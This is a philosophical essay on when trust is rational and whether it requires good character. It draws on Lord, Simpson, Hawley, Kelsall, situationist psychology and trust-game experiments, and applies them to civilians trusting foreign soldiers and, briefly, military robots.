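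Modest evidence can make the driver's trust rational. The mechanic has repaired her car well before, her neighbours are satisfied with his work, and he shows her the worn parts he has replaced. All of this evidence concerns his conduct in the garage, and Lord thinks it is enough because the driver trusts him only within the scope of his role. Similarly, I may trust a friend to be honest with me without supposing that he tells his mother the truth.

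The evidence also does not show his motive. He may be proud of his work, want the driver's custom, or be afraid of an inspector. Lord says that the driver can trust him regardless of why he fulfils his role, as long as she has evidence that he is likely to keep fulfilling it. Motives can therefore still matter as evidence. If the driver finds out that he is honest only for the sake of repeat business and is about to sell the garage, his good record no longer gives her much reason to trust him. But she does not have to investigate his motives before trusting him; she only has to take notice if she learns something about them that makes his record a poor guide.

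Cogley might not count the driver as trusting her mechanic. He says that if a dry cleaner returned a customer's new shirt with a tear in it, we would naturally describe her as angrily disappointed, not betrayed. In his view, what she is entitled to expect comes from the dry cleaner's role in the economic system, and this supports something other than the trust that people can betray. She could feel betrayed if the two had become friendly over the years, exchanged personal news and shown real concern for each other. By this standard, the driver trusts her mechanic only if they are on similar terms, and then she would be counting on his good will after all.

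Lord's example therefore fits Hawley's account better than Cogley's. The mechanic has committed himself to mending the car, and the driver relies on him to do it. The brake-pad example also suggests that Cogley's explanation of betrayal is too narrow. A motorist who breaks down far from home and will never see the mechanic again has no important relationship with him to lose. If he charges her for brake pads he hasn't fitted, he betrays her as much as he would a regular customer. Cogley could answer that she is only angry at being cheated, but it is hard to see why she would need a few years of friendly conversation with the mechanic to feel betrayed.

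Lord adds that a trustee can be trusted to do something immoral if the relationship involves it, so a criminal could trust a colleague to help rob a bank. Suppose one robber goes inside while another waits in the car. The first expects the driver to wait, and the driver knows this, though neither needs to think the other is a good man. If the driver leaves when he hears a siren, the man inside will feel betrayed, not just unlucky. His trust may have been rational, because the driver had waited for him on several earlier jobs.

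It is less clear that the driver owes it to his partner to wait, since people ordinarily have no moral obligation to help with a robbery. Nickel's account requires only that the robber ascribe an obligation to the driver, and the robber may well do so. Simion and Willard-Kyle say that the obligations relevant to trustworthiness need not be ethical, so a professional thief can be maximally trustworthy in fulfilling contracts to obtain illicit goods. Kelsall thinks that betrayal consists in encouraging people to depend on you and then letting them down, which can happen even when letting them down is morally right. This seems correct, since a driver who thinks of the frightened bank clerks and goes to the police does the right thing but also betrays his partner. But "obligation" must then mean something weaker than moral duty, perhaps only what each has led the other to expect.

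### Trusting someone as a friend

Friendship is the hardest case for accounts of trust that don't require a particular motive. In one of Kelsall's examples, John tells a secret to Charlie, whom he believes to be one of his closest friends, and Charlie promises to keep it. In fact Charlie doesn't like John, and keeps the secret only because John is wealthy and well connected. On Hawley's account, Charlie seems trustworthy, since he keeps his commitment. Yet John would be deeply hurt to discover Charlie's motive, and reluctant to trust him again. Hawley acknowledges that such examples are a problem for her.

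Kelsall's solution is to distinguish *trusting-to* from *trusting-as*. Trusting-to is the familiar three-place relation, in which John trusts Charlie to keep a secret. But people trust each other to do things within some wider social relationship, and Kelsall calls this wider trust trusting-as. John trusts Charlie to keep the secret *as a friend*, and the beggar trusts the woman who made the vow *as a Christian*. Even two anonymous players in an economic experiment trust or distrust each other as strangers, and researchers use this to predict how they will behave.

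The task and the relationship impose different requirements. Keeping a secret takes discretion, so a compulsive gossip would not be trustworthy with John's secret however fond of John he was. Charlie, however discreet, is not trustworthy as a friend because he lacks the good will that friendship involves. The Christian has to act from religious duty, and some other relationships may require no particular motive. Lord also allows for exceptions, saying that caring for the other person is usually part of a close friendship. Someone who trusts a friend to look after her therefore needs evidence that he would do it because she is his friend, and not out of self-interest.

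One objection to Kelsall's account is that it reintroduces a motive when it was supposed to do without one. He replies that requiring good will only in some cases is no more ad hoc than allowing the required skills to vary. Keeping secrets and repairing brakes take different skills, neither of which is part of trust in general, and the same can be true of good will. He also argues that any theory that builds a single motive into trust will fail somewhere. Baier's account excludes the Christian, while Hardin's includes her but can't explain what is wrong with Charlie.

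This explains well why we sometimes demand a motive and sometimes do not. But Kelsall also suggests that Charlie may not have kept his commitment at all, because John expected him to keep it out of good will. This seems strained, since Charlie promised not to tell anyone and has told no one. It is more natural to say that he kept his promise but deceived John about being his friend. Bennett's example of Andrea and Ben also suggests that commitments cannot explain everything that friends count on. Ben could commit himself to being honest with Andrea and making time for her, but he could hardly commit himself to continuing to enjoy her company. If so, trusting someone as a friend involves an expectation beyond the one Hawley describes.

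Kelsall's other main example compares two characters from *Dracula*. Renfield serves the count out of fear and a wish for immortality, and Kelsall stipulates that these motives never fail. Van Helsing helps his friends Jonathan and Mina Harker out of good will, but might desert them in some extreme circumstances. If being trustworthy just means being reliable, Renfield is the more trustworthy of the two. Kelsall accepts that Renfield is more trustworthy as a minion than Van Helsing is as a friend. But in his view Renfield can never be trustworthy as a friend, which is a richer and finer thing. He adds that trust between friends usually lasts longer in practice, since the Harkers, unlike Dracula, don't have to keep their helper frightened and hopeful of immortality.

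Many people will still resist calling Renfield trustworthy. Jones excludes fear as a motive, and Simpson thinks that people who act under threat do not cooperate freely. Someone who thinks trustworthiness requires no particular motive can partly agree, because a promise made under threat does not usually bind the promiser. If Dracula terrified Renfield into promising obedience, then Renfield arguably has no commitment for Dracula to rely on. The mechanic who fears the inspector is different, because he took on the repair freely and only his reason for doing it properly involves fear.

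### When a norm is enough

A pedestrian trusts drivers to stop at a red light although she has never met them. Simion and Willard-Kyle ask whether she needs a reason to trust them. *Reductivists* think people are entitled to trust someone only if they have reasons to think he will do what they trust him to do. *Anti-reductivists* think people are often entitled to trust by default. However, reductivism seems to imply that young children are not entitled to trust their parents, since they cannot yet understand reasons for doing so, and anti-reductivism seems to permit gullibility.

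Simion and Willard-Kyle propose that if there is an operative norm that obliges someone to do something, other people have a default entitlement to trust them to do it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a norm is operative, people generally comply with it, even if they could gain by breaking it.
2. So trusting people to comply is reliable enough.
3. Reliable trust of this kind does not need further support from the trustor's own reasons, unless something defeats it.

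Simion and Willard-Kyle support the first step by pointing out that people do join the back of queues and stop at red lights. Others punish those who don't with angry looks and car horns, and most people comply from habit without weighing up whether to. Simion and Willard-Kyle also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $100, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested responder would accept a single dollar, but proposers tend to offer closer to a 60/40 split, and responders tend to reject very unequal offers. Simion and Willard-Kyle infer that responders are willing to give up money to enforce a norm of fairness, and that proposers know this.

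These experiments support the argument only indirectly, because a willingness to punish unfair offers does not show that mechanics fit the brake pads they charge for. The responders also became less willing to punish unfair offers as the sums grew. In an experiment that Simion and Willard-Kyle cite, only one of 24 responders rejected an offer when the stakes were highest. Simion and Willard-Kyle expect this, since enough money can outweigh the default. But norms may then offer the least protection when the trustee has the most to gain, as the weaver's agent does when she sends him the piece of cloth worth 300.

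The entitlement disappears if the trustor has evidence that people often break the norm. Simion and Willard-Kyle give the example of a norm that pedestrians cross the street only at designated crossings. A driver who has seen people ignore it every day is not entitled to trust them to follow it. Neither is a driver who has lived in the city for six years and *should* have noticed. If someone knows that garages in her town routinely charge for work they have not done, she needs a particular reason to trust the one she uses.

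Simion and Willard-Kyle raise a harder case themselves. They agree that it would be reckless to leave one's children at a stranger's house without first finding out about her. Yet a stranger who has agreed to look after children is surely obliged to look after them, so a parent would seem to have a default entitlement to trust her. Simion and Willard-Kyle can reply that the entitlement they defend is epistemic, not practical or moral. When lives are at stake, even a small probability that someone will break the norm can matter. A parent might therefore be entitled to believe that a stranger will do what she has agreed to do, but foolish to hand over the children on that basis. This position is sensible, but it makes their conclusion less useful to someone who has to decide what to do.

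Reductivists can also object that the general reliability of norms is itself a reason to trust, so the entitlement is not a default. Simion and Willard-Kyle answer that there can be a reason to trust someone without the trustor having that reason. A child at a crossing who has never thought about why people obey norms can be entitled to trust the drivers, and so can a philosopher who rejects Simion and Willard-Kyle's explanation. Simpson would say instead that the norm makes a stranger's word good evidence. This disagreement matters little to the question about motives, because on either view the trustor needs no evidence that this particular stranger has a good motive.

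These cases may not all involve trust that people can betray. Simion and Willard-Kyle regard queue-jumping as a flagrant violation of trust, and think this explains why it makes people so angry when it does them so little harm. Cogley thinks that drivers may reasonably be angry at someone who goes out of turn at a junction, but that this person has not betrayed them. If he is right, the default entitlement covers many cases that he would call reliance rather than trust.

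### Whether honouring commitments is a kind of character

Someone who thinks trust requires good character could reply that these accounts require it too, under another name. A person who can be counted on to fulfil her obligations seems to have something very like good character in Simpson's minimal sense. Kelsall describes Hawley's trustworthy person as having the intention and competence to keep her commitments, and the judgement to avoid ones she will be unable to keep. We ordinarily praise someone's character for these qualities, and Simpson came to treat trustworthiness as a virtue.

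But a trustor often needs the trusted person to be disposed to do only one kind of thing. The mechanic may be conscientious about brakes but cheat at cards and neglect his mother. If his conscientiousness about brakes counts as good character, then the ambitious Brett also has good character until the promotion committee votes, and so does nearly everyone anyone has reason to trust. The claim that trust requires good character would then be true but would not exclude anyone who can be relied on to do his part.

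A disposition to fulfil obligations also does not require finding anything valuable, whereas even Simpson's minimal definition of character does. One mechanic may think it wrong to cheat his customers. Another may have learned the trade from a careful master and do every repair properly out of habit, without ever asking himself why. He wants to finish the job and be paid, so he has motives, but neither Hawley nor Kelp and Simion require them to be good or to match the first mechanic's. Both mechanics would act the same way in certain circumstances, but this does not settle why they would.

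The objection is more successful when the trustor needs the trusted person to have a very strong disposition that covers many kinds of situation. Neither self-interest nor the wish for esteem gives the neighbour with the ring much reason to keep his promise, and he is unlikely to have a habit that covers the case. If he would still send the ring, and would do the same for people he did not love, the best explanation is probably that he takes his commitments seriously for their own sake. This seriousness is both a character trait and a motive, so a dying woman who asks whether he will send the ring is in practice asking whether he takes his commitments seriously in this way.

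Even then, she needs something narrower than good character as most people would understand it. A getaway driver might never leave a partner behind, whatever reward the police offered him. His disposition to honour his commitments is very firm, and it is reasonable to call it part of his character, but it is harder to call it good character when he uses it to rob banks.

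## Whether good character can be known, and whether it serves the one who trusts

The dying woman with the ring has probably lived next door to her neighbour for years and may have a fair idea of how he treats his promises, but Simpson's farmer has watched a foreign patrol pass through his village for a few months. Lord argues that people in the farmer's position can seldom find out whether a soldier has a good character, and have less reason to look for one than Simpson supposes. She thinks trust in good character is probably not the most common kind of trust, and that in a counter-insurgency war it is neither feasible nor necessary, and may not even be desirable.

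### What good conduct reveals

Lord thinks such trust is uncommon partly because a trustee of good character has to weigh the trustor's reliance on him against everything else that matters morally, and then act consistently on his conclusion. A rational trustor also needs evidence that he does this. Hardin had already argued that such evidence comes only from knowing a person well. Lord explains that the trustor would have to see the trustee act in varied situations over a long period and understand why he acted as he did. A man who returns a lost purse while his employer is watching may be honest, or he may want to keep his job.

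Soldiers' character is especially hard to judge because an army controls them so closely. The government sets their objectives, the rules of the force govern how they treat civilians, and their officers and comrades watch them. Since a soldier who breaks the rules can expect punishment, a selfish soldier has almost as much reason to behave well as a decent one. Wright (2010) argues more generally in *Trust and trustworthiness* that the more other reasons a trustee has to comply, the harder it is to tell whether he gave any weight to the trust itself.

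A constructed example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the farmer thinks a soldier is equally likely to be good or merely self-interested. Good soldiers do what civilians count on them to do 99% of the time, whether or not anyone is checking. Self-interested soldiers do it 95% of the time under scrutiny, but only 40% of the time without it. The farmer then learns of five occasions on which the soldier did as he should. According to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the probability that the soldier is good is now

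0.99⁵ / (0.99⁵ + q⁵),

where q is the rate at which self-interested soldiers comply. (The even starting odds cancel out.) If all five occasions were under scrutiny, q is 0.95 and the probability is about 55%, hardly more than the farmer started with. If none of them were, q is 0.4 and the probability is about 99%.

One good act without scrutiny is as strong evidence of good character as about 22 good acts under scrutiny. To become 99% sure of the soldier's character from scrutinised conduct alone, the farmer would need to see 112 good acts in a row. A lapse under scrutiny is much stronger evidence than a good act, because self-interested soldiers lapse under scrutiny five times as often as good ones, and a single lapse cancels the evidence from about 39 good acts. Lord mentions the common view that trust is easier to lose than to gain, and with these numbers that would be true for a farmer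 who reasoned perfectly.

But as long as the scrutiny continues, the farmer hardly needs to know the soldier's character. After five good acts under scrutiny, the probability that the soldier will comply a sixth time is

0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.95,

or about 97%. The farmer could have expected almost exactly the same before he had seen the soldier do anything. He can rely on the soldier's interest in avoiding punishment, as Hardin would recommend, and leave the question of character open.

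If the soldier goes out alone the next day, the probability that he will comply unwatched is only about 73%, even though he has complied five times. If those five good acts had also been unwatched, it would be about 98%. So the controls that keep the farmer safe now also prevent him from learning whether he would be safe without them. Lord is right that the farmer can often manage without this knowledge, but he would need it in the situations Simpson has in mind, when nobody will punish a betrayal or the patrol is about to leave.

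The example makes the farmer's task look easier than it is, because there are only two kinds of soldier and he knows how often each complies. It is also unclear how he could observe an unwatched act, since he would be watching it himself. At best he may learn later what a soldier did while believing that nobody who mattered would hear of it, perhaps from a shepherd boy who saw the soldier put back money he had found in an empty house.

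### Borrowed judgement and presumed decency

In 2013, Simpson gave two replies to Hardin. One was that a trustor need not gather all the evidence herself, because she can rely on the judgement of other people or of an institution the trustee belongs to. A patient who has never met a surgeon can rely on the hospital that employs the surgeon. Lord suggests that civilians in a war might similarly consider whether a force belongs to NATO, acts for the United Nations or is committed to the Geneva Conventions.

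She objects that this reply begs the question. The farmer would first need to know that he could trust the institution to vouch for a soldier's whole character, and most institutions vouch for much less. A military academy can certify that an officer knows the laws of war, but not that he will be kind to a frightened child. The farmer would need several sources and a reason to trust each of them. Some institutions also offer only general principles, which soldiers can interpret in different ways. Lord thinks that civilians in a war zone could not realistically check all this.

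This is convincing about distant institutions but less so about people the farmer already knows. If his cousin's village has lived beside the same patrol for two years, he can ask his cousin, whose honesty he has had thirty years to judge. He relies on his cousin's knowledge of the soldiers and his own knowledge of his cousin, so the demand for evidence doesn't go on forever. The cousin may also have seen the soldiers when no officer was present. But if he saw them only at a checkpoint while their commander was watching, his testimony has the same weakness as the farmer's own observations.

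Simpson's other reply was that people may presume someone has a decent character when decency is common enough in the population and a mistake would not matter too much. Lord answers that neither condition is likely to hold in a counter-insurgency war. Civilians' lives are often at stake, and they may not see foreign soldiers, let alone robots, as part of a population they can presume to be decent.

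High stakes can defeat the presumption even where decency is widespread. If nine soldiers in ten were good in the earlier example, the farmer could expect a soldier he knew nothing about to comply about 93% of the time, even without scrutiny. That is enough if he wants directions to the market, but not if he expects to die in the other 7% of cases. Simpson's reply works well for ordinary trust between strangers in a peaceful town, but his own example of the patrol is one of the cases where it works worst.

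In his later book, Simpson similarly concedes that trust is unstable when betrayal is attractive and the trustee would lose little by it, or when the trustee has a weak character or gives in easily to temptation. He calls this "hardly a marginal possibility". If someone also knows too little about the trustee, the trustee's apparent acceptance of her trust gives her little assurance, and force or deceit may work better than trust. Simpson thinks she still has a moral reason to prefer trust, because it expresses respect, but this reason gives her no further evidence that the trustee is trustworthy.

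### Whether people have stable characters

The example of the soldier depends on some people behaving well whether or not anyone is watching. Philosophers called situationists, including John Doris and Gilbert Harman, doubt that many people are like this. They argue that conduct depends much more on circumstances, including trivial ones, than on traits such as honesty or compassion. The farmer already lacks evidence of good character, and if the situationists are right, there may also be little of it for him to find.

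The situationists rely on psychological experiments, which D'Cruz (2015) summarises in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*. In a 1972 study, people who had just found a dime were 22 times more likely than others to help a woman who had dropped some papers. In another study, people in a hurry were six times less likely to help someone in distress. In a third, the noise of a lawn mower made people five times less likely to help an injured man. Stanley Milgram found that people would give what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter politely asked them to. When asked afterwards, participants commonly deny that such influences made any difference.

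Doris accepts that a person may behave the same way each time a similar situation recurs, which he calls *stability*. But he thinks the evidence rules out *consistency*, which is reliably showing a trait across many different kinds of situation. People may have very local traits, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with their friends, without being courageous in general. A driver who trusts her mechanic to repair brakes in his own garage may need only stability, since he has done the same job many times under much the same conditions. The farmer needs consistency, because he wants the soldier to behave well at a wedding, in an ambush and on his last day in the district.

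Defenders of character reply that the experiments test a crude idea of virtue, because they record what people do in a single unusual situation and ignore how those people reason. Situationists respond that people often fail to act on their considered values, so good reasoning may not help a trustor much. This response has some force when the trustor depends on what someone will do.

Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* offers a different reply, based on evidence from ordinary acquaintance. It mainly targets Christian Miller, who accepts that people have consistent traits but thinks that most of these traits are morally mixed. On Miller's view, a man may help others when he feels guilty and ignore them when helping might embarrass him, so neither "compassionate" nor "callous" describes him accurately. Westra compares observers of such a man to doctors who know of only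 two viruses and face patients with a third that shares some symptoms of each. The doctors would often disagree about the same patient's diagnosis. If Miller were right, people who know the same man should similarly disagree about his character.

People's judgements of their own character often agree with other people's judgements of them. In studies of students who knew each other well, people's ratings of their own honesty, fairness and modesty correlated at 0.52 to 0.54 with the ratings others gave them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The agreement is stronger between people who know each other better, which suggests that the ratings don't merely reflect shared stereotypes. Other people's ratings also predict how fairly someone will divide money in a game where the recipient cannot refuse. Westra concludes that ordinary judgements of character detect something real.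 But correlations of this size still allow many mistakes, and a trustor needs to be right about one particular person.

Westra also questions the experiments on helping because they almost always test whether someone helps a stranger, whereas we usually call people compassionate because of how they treat their relatives, friends and colleagues. People spend about 60% of their social time with only 15 others, and give them most of their support too. Westra therefore predicts that helping is much more common between people who know each other, and says that researchers need to test this in everyday life.

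This defence of character helps the dying woman but not the farmer. If people are most dependably kind within their own circle, a soldier's comrades may correctly call him generous and loyal, but their judgement may be a poor guide to how he will treat a villager he has never met. If agreement about someone's character grows with acquaintance, Hardin was right that knowing it takes time. The evidence against situationism thus gives some support to Lord's claim about counter-insurgency.

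D'Cruz asks what would happen to trust if everyone accepted situationism. Doris advises people who value fidelity to decline dinner with a flirtatious colleague, since they should doubt their ability to resist once they have been drinking. D'Cruz calls this hedging and argues that, as a general policy, it excludes trust. In his example, Seth promises Ingrid not to eat the macaroons she has saved for her guests. If she buys ice cream on the way home in case he eats them, she does not really trust him to keep his promise. A parent who insures the car before lending it to a teenager can still trust the teenager if she is guarding against accidents rather than bad faith.

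D'Cruz admits that these unwelcome consequences do not make situationism false. They may also be narrower than he thinks. Ingrid needs to believe Seth will leave the macaroons alone tonight, and a local trait could support that belief if he has kept many similar promises in the same kitchen. Situationism is a greater threat to trust in a person as a whole, or to trust that must cover unforeseen events. It also suggests that a trustor should find out about the trustee's surroundings. Maria Merritt, who is sympathetic to situationism, thinks good conduct usually depends on what the people around us expect. The farmer might therefore learn more from what the patrol's officers tolerate than from studying each soldier.

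### How people use evidence of character

Lord argues for her claim about the most common kind of trust but does not count cases. Laboratory experiments do not count them either, but they can show how people use information about character. Many use the trust game, in which a sender can keep a sum of money or pass some of it to a receiver. The experimenter multiplies the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much to return.

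Zheng and colleagues (2023) changed the game so that the sender also depended on the receiver's competence. If the receiver solved a numerical puzzle, the experimenter multiplied the sender's money by eight. If he failed, the sender lost it. The receiver had decided beforehand to return either half of any proceeds, which the researchers treated as a sign of high character, or nothing. Before choosing how much to send, the sender saw how the receiver had behaved and performed earlier. Senders thought they were playing with another person, but the receiver was a computer program.

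The first experiment used 328 students and imaginary euros. The other three used online participants, who played with lottery tickets for a real prize. The 648 participants in the second saw a record of five earlier rounds. The receiver had shared, or succeeded, in either four of those rounds or one. In the third, 1,000 participants saw one earlier round, and those who sent anything could then play again with the same receiver. The fourth, with 500 participants, had the same two rounds but required even a selfish receiver to return at least a quarter. The table gives the average amount senders passed, out of ten.

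| Experiment | Generous and able | Generous, not able | Selfish but able | Selfish, not able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.29 | 3.11 | 1.98 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 3.99 | 2.98 | 2.36 | 2.50 |
| 3, first round | 4.75 | 3.62 | 2.77 | 2.84 |
| 3, second round | 6.06 | 2.80 | 2.06 | 1.86 |
| 4, first round | 5.15 | 3.79 | 4.79 | 3.29 |
| 4, second round | 6.71 | 3.81 | 5.86 | 2.82 |

In the first three experiments, skill at the puzzle made people send more only to generous receivers. They sent selfish receivers about the same small amount regardless of skill. A sensible investor would do the same, since a skilled receiver who keeps everything is no more use to her than an unskilled one. In the fourth experiment, the rules guaranteed a return, and people sent more to skilled receivers whether they were generous or selfish. In the first round of that experiment, the receiver's generosity no longer made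 a statistically detectable difference to how much people sent.

The first three experiments give Simpson some support, because people who had information about character clearly used it. They may even have given it more weight than the expected return justified. In the second experiment, anyone who treated the receiver's record as a guide to the odds should have expected 0.64 tickets back for each ticket sent (0.8 × 0.2 × 4), whether the receiver was generous but unskilled or selfish but skilled. On these odds, people should have sent nothing to either, yet they sent the generous receiver 2.98 tickets on average and the selfish one 2.36.

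The fourth experiment is better evidence for Lord. Once an outside rule protected the senders, they could rely on selfish receivers, much as the farmer can rely on a self-interested soldier whose officers are watching. The rule also seems to have made character harder to judge. In the first round of the third experiment, people rated selfish receivers at 2.94 out of 7 for character and generous ones at 3.91. In the fourth, the ratings were 4.02 and 4.18, too close for the researchers to detect a difference. People may have given selfish receivers credit for what the rule forced them to return, although they may also have thought better of anyone who returned a profit.

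These results don't show how often people trust on the basis of character, because the experimenters gave the senders information that Lord says is hard to obtain. Zheng and colleagues also use "character" to mean something closer to Baier's good will than to a settled concern for what is valuable. Their questionnaire asked whether the receiver cared about the participant's needs and welfare, and a receiver could share half the proceeds out of fairness or habit, or because he wanted senders to keep investing.

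The amount someone sends measures reliance. A sender may pass on five tickets because she predicts a profit, enjoys gambling or wants to be kind, and none of these reasons requires her to expect the receiver to take her into account. It is also hard to infer from the amount she keeps that she would feel betrayed if he returned nothing. Even if every sender had trusted generous receivers in the full sense, this would show that people do so, not that doing so is rational.

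Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser came closer to measuring something that distinguishes trust from prediction. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2003), they compared a trust game with an otherwise identical game in which chance decided the outcome. They asked each player for the lowest probability of a good outcome at which she would give up a guaranteed payment and take the risk. Suppose she can choose between a guaranteed 10 and a risk that pays either 16 or 6. If she cares only about her average winnings, she should accept any probability of the 16 above 40%, whether a person or chance decides the outcome. Players demanded a higher probability when another person would decide than when chance would.

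The researchers call the difference betrayal aversion. Harvard Magazine (2006) put the gap at 10 to 20 per cent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found the same general pattern in those three countries and in China, Oman and Turkey. People seem to mind being let down by someone as well as losing the money, which fits the philosophers' view that failures of trust hurt in a special way.

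It is less clear that the players risked *betrayal* in the philosophers' sense. They played once with a stranger who had promised them nothing and held no role that required him to be fair. On Hawley's account, such a stranger has no commitment to break, and on Cogley's there is no relationship to damage. The players may simply have disliked being at another person's mercy. Even if they feared betrayal, the experiments measure how much assurance they wanted, and that assurance could have come from the other player's interests as well as his character.

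Outside controls may not be able to replace character everywhere. In *The Elasticity of Trust*, Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser studied arrangements that reduce the expected cost of betrayal. They found that the likelihood and cost of betrayal affected people's willingness to trust more in Switzerland and the United States than in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. A Western army that promises foreign civilians compensation or tighter discipline may therefore reassure them less than it would civilians at home. How far this applies to villagers in a war is uncertain, because the participants could lose only money.

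### Trusting a foreign army

Lord argues that civilians cannot feasibly base their trust in a counter-insurgency force on the soldiers' good character, even if the soldiers have good character. Civilians judge character by their own values, which the soldiers may not share. She cites Egnell, who described the values of the international coalition in Afghanistan as "oceans apart" from those of local people. Legitimacy there often depended on identity and cultural affinity, which a foreign soldier cannot acquire by behaving well. For example, a soldier who insists on speaking directly to a farmer's wife may insult her family even though, by his own standards, he is showing her respect.

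Simpson can answer that people everywhere value some of the same things, such as the lives of their children. Lord thinks the differences may still matter more than the overlap, because trust is so easily lost. Soldiers and civilians may also share values but rank them differently. Both may prize loyalty and integrity, but Simpson himself says soldiers care most about completing their task. A patrol that drives through a field of ripe wheat to reach an ambush in time may have acted well by military standards, but the family that planted the wheat will probably disagree.

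This makes trust in foreign soldiers' character difficult, but Lord has not shown that it is impossible. A farmer who doesn't share a soldier's religion or manners can still notice when the soldier gives his own water to a thirsty child. Her argument is strongest for the early months of a war, when civilians know little about the soldiers except that they are foreign.

She also thinks that good character is unnecessary, partly because civilians may care more about the force as a whole than about individual soldiers. Commanders and politicians decide what the force is there to do and how soldiers may treat civilians. If the army has orders to leave, one kind corporal cannot keep it in the village. Lord adds that winning "hearts and minds" may depend largely on aid, development and information. Egnell suggests that this work may not require soldiers, and that civilians may trust soldiers less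 if the soldiers do humanitarian work badly.

Soldiers could still ruin such efforts by mistreating people at checkpoints. Lord accepts this, but thinks civilians could have enough confidence in soldiers without considering their characters, and that merely predictive trust might be enough. If so, she and Simpson disagree even before the question of character arises, because he thinks the army needs civilians to trust it normatively. A farmer who only predicts that a patrol will leave him alone may stay out of its way, which could be enough if the army wants a quiet road, but his prediction is less useful if the army wants him to say where the bomb is, since he then has to depend on what the soldiers do with his information.

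But trusting someone with information does not always require thinking well of him. Simpson gives the example of a client whose financial adviser sold her an unsuitable product to earn the commission. She is angry, but she stays with him because he knows the right people and can offer her good deals. When he later assures her that she wants a particular trade, she may take his word for it. Simpson doubts that this is a trusting relationship but thinks it may include instances of trust. The farmer might decide that a sergeant is a brute but protects his informants because he needs them.

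Controls on the whole force also cannot replace a soldier's own judgement when his orders don't cover the situation, as when the wedding party reaches the checkpoint. Lord's claim that character is unnecessary is therefore more plausible when civilians are only tolerating an army than when they are trusting it with their lives.

### When a good person refuses

A trustor who finds a person of good character may still not get what she wants from him. Wright distinguishes being trustworthy from doing as one is asked. On his account, a trustworthy person recognises the value of the trust he has received and uses this to help him decide rationally how to act. In one of his examples, a man goes into hospital for an operation and trusts someone else to run his small factory. If that person stays in bed out of laziness, he has not valued the owner's trust properly and is untrustworthy, but he can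 still be trustworthy if he refuses because he is not qualified and would be risking his life.

Wright argues mainly against Hardin, whom he reads as treating trustworthiness as compliance. In one of his objections, two people trust a man to do incompatible things, though he has promised nothing. A friend trusts the man never to steal from him, while the man's starving partner trusts him to steal food from anyone, including the friend. If trustworthiness is compliance, the man will be both trustworthy and untrustworthy whatever he does. Wright thinks the man can be trustworthy towards both if he gives each one's trust its proper weight, even if he then steals the friend's food.

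This is not a problem for Hardin, since someone can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. Wright's own verdict is harder to accept. The friend may forgive the theft, but he would hardly say that the man had proved trustworthy towards him, and he would be sensible to lock his larder. The man Wright describes deserves respect for how he decides, but someone with food to lose also wants to know what he will decide.

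Lord uses Wright's distinction to argue that good character may be undesirable in a counter-insurgency force. Some civilians may expect soldiers to shoot insurgents on sight, whereas a soldier of good character might hesitate and try to capture them. Suppose good soldiers would shoot 40% of the time, and self-interested soldiers under orders 95%. A farmer who thinks a soldier is equally likely to be either kind should expect him to shoot about two times in three. If the farmer learns that the soldier is good, he should lower his estimate to 40%. Good character is therefore evidence that someone will do what the trustor expects only if a good person would think that action right.

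Whether the refusal is a defect depends partly on whose point of view we take. Suppose the farmer has quarrelled with his neighbour over a well and tells the patrol that the neighbour is an insurgent. A decent soldier will want to check before he kicks in the door. This frustrates the farmer, but next month the neighbour may accuse him. Someone who doesn't know whether he will be accuser or accused is safer with soldiers who would refuse to act on either man's word alone. Their good character protects the village and, over time, probably the farmer too, even though it makes them less obedient to him.

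Lord adds that commanders may not want soldiers who question the morality of the war or of their orders. Civilians may have reason to prefer such soldiers. If a commander orders reprisals against a village, its people will be better off with soldiers who refuse than with soldiers who can be relied on to obey.

Good character can still endanger a trustor who has asked for nothing wrong. Suppose the farmer has told a soldier where the bomb is, and the soldier has promised to keep the farmer's name secret. A week later, the soldier could save twenty people by revealing the name. A conscientious man might give full weight to the farmer's trust and still decide that he has to reveal it. The farmer would have been safer with a narrower man who never breaks a promise, or even with the sergeant who protects his informants because he needs them.

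Philosophers disagree about how trustworthy people should use their discretion. Shemmer considers five standards and rejects four, so the farmer can hardly assume that the soldier shares his idea of what a good man would do. The farmer could at least ask beforehand whether anything would make the soldier reveal the farmer's name. An honest soldier might admit that something would, and the farmer could then decide to keep quiet about the bomb.

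## Whether a trustee needs motives, or any attributes at all

Lord lets the customer ignore the mechanic's motives as long as his record is good, but the mechanic still has motives of some kind. She also makes two bolder claims. One is that a trustee may not need motives at all, so people could rationally trust something that wants nothing. The other is that people may trust a robot whatever it is really like, because it may be enough for the robot to *seem* to have what a trustee needs.

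Lord has a particular reason to look for such weak requirements. Simpson thinks that sending robots to war in place of soldiers has a moral advantage, but that this advantage would disappear if the robots had motives. If civilians could trust robots without motives, a government could win their trust and keep the advantage.

### Desires as a risk

Some philosophers think that recognising a good reason can be enough to move someone to act. If Brett sees that the children are waiting, he may fetch them for that reason alone. Others think that a reason moves only someone who also has a suitable desire, such as a wish to keep children safe. Lord argues that if desires are needed, motives could make a robot *less* fit to be trusted, because it might want something else more. Brett could fail in the same way if he stayed in the pub despite knowing that he ought to be at the school.

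The checkpoint case gives this argument some support. A soldier may fire at the wedding party because he is afraid to die, whereas a machine with no wish to survive could wait to see what the guests do. Lord mentions that robots may also be sturdy enough to immobilise insurgents instead of killing them, and may decide more calmly because they have no emotions.

But the argument would also count against trusting people. All human trustees have desires that could overwhelm their reasons, yet it is often rational to trust them. Whether it is rational depends on what they want and how badly. A soldier who has grown fond of the farmer's children may protect them even when his orders no longer give him a reason to. Removing his desires would remove this fondness along with his fear.

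Lord also doesn't describe a trustee that takes the farmer into account without having a motive. If reasons can move an agent directly, a robot that responds to the farmer's danger has a motive even though it has no desires. If reasons can move an agent only through a desire, Lord still has to explain how the farmer's danger could influence a robot that has none.

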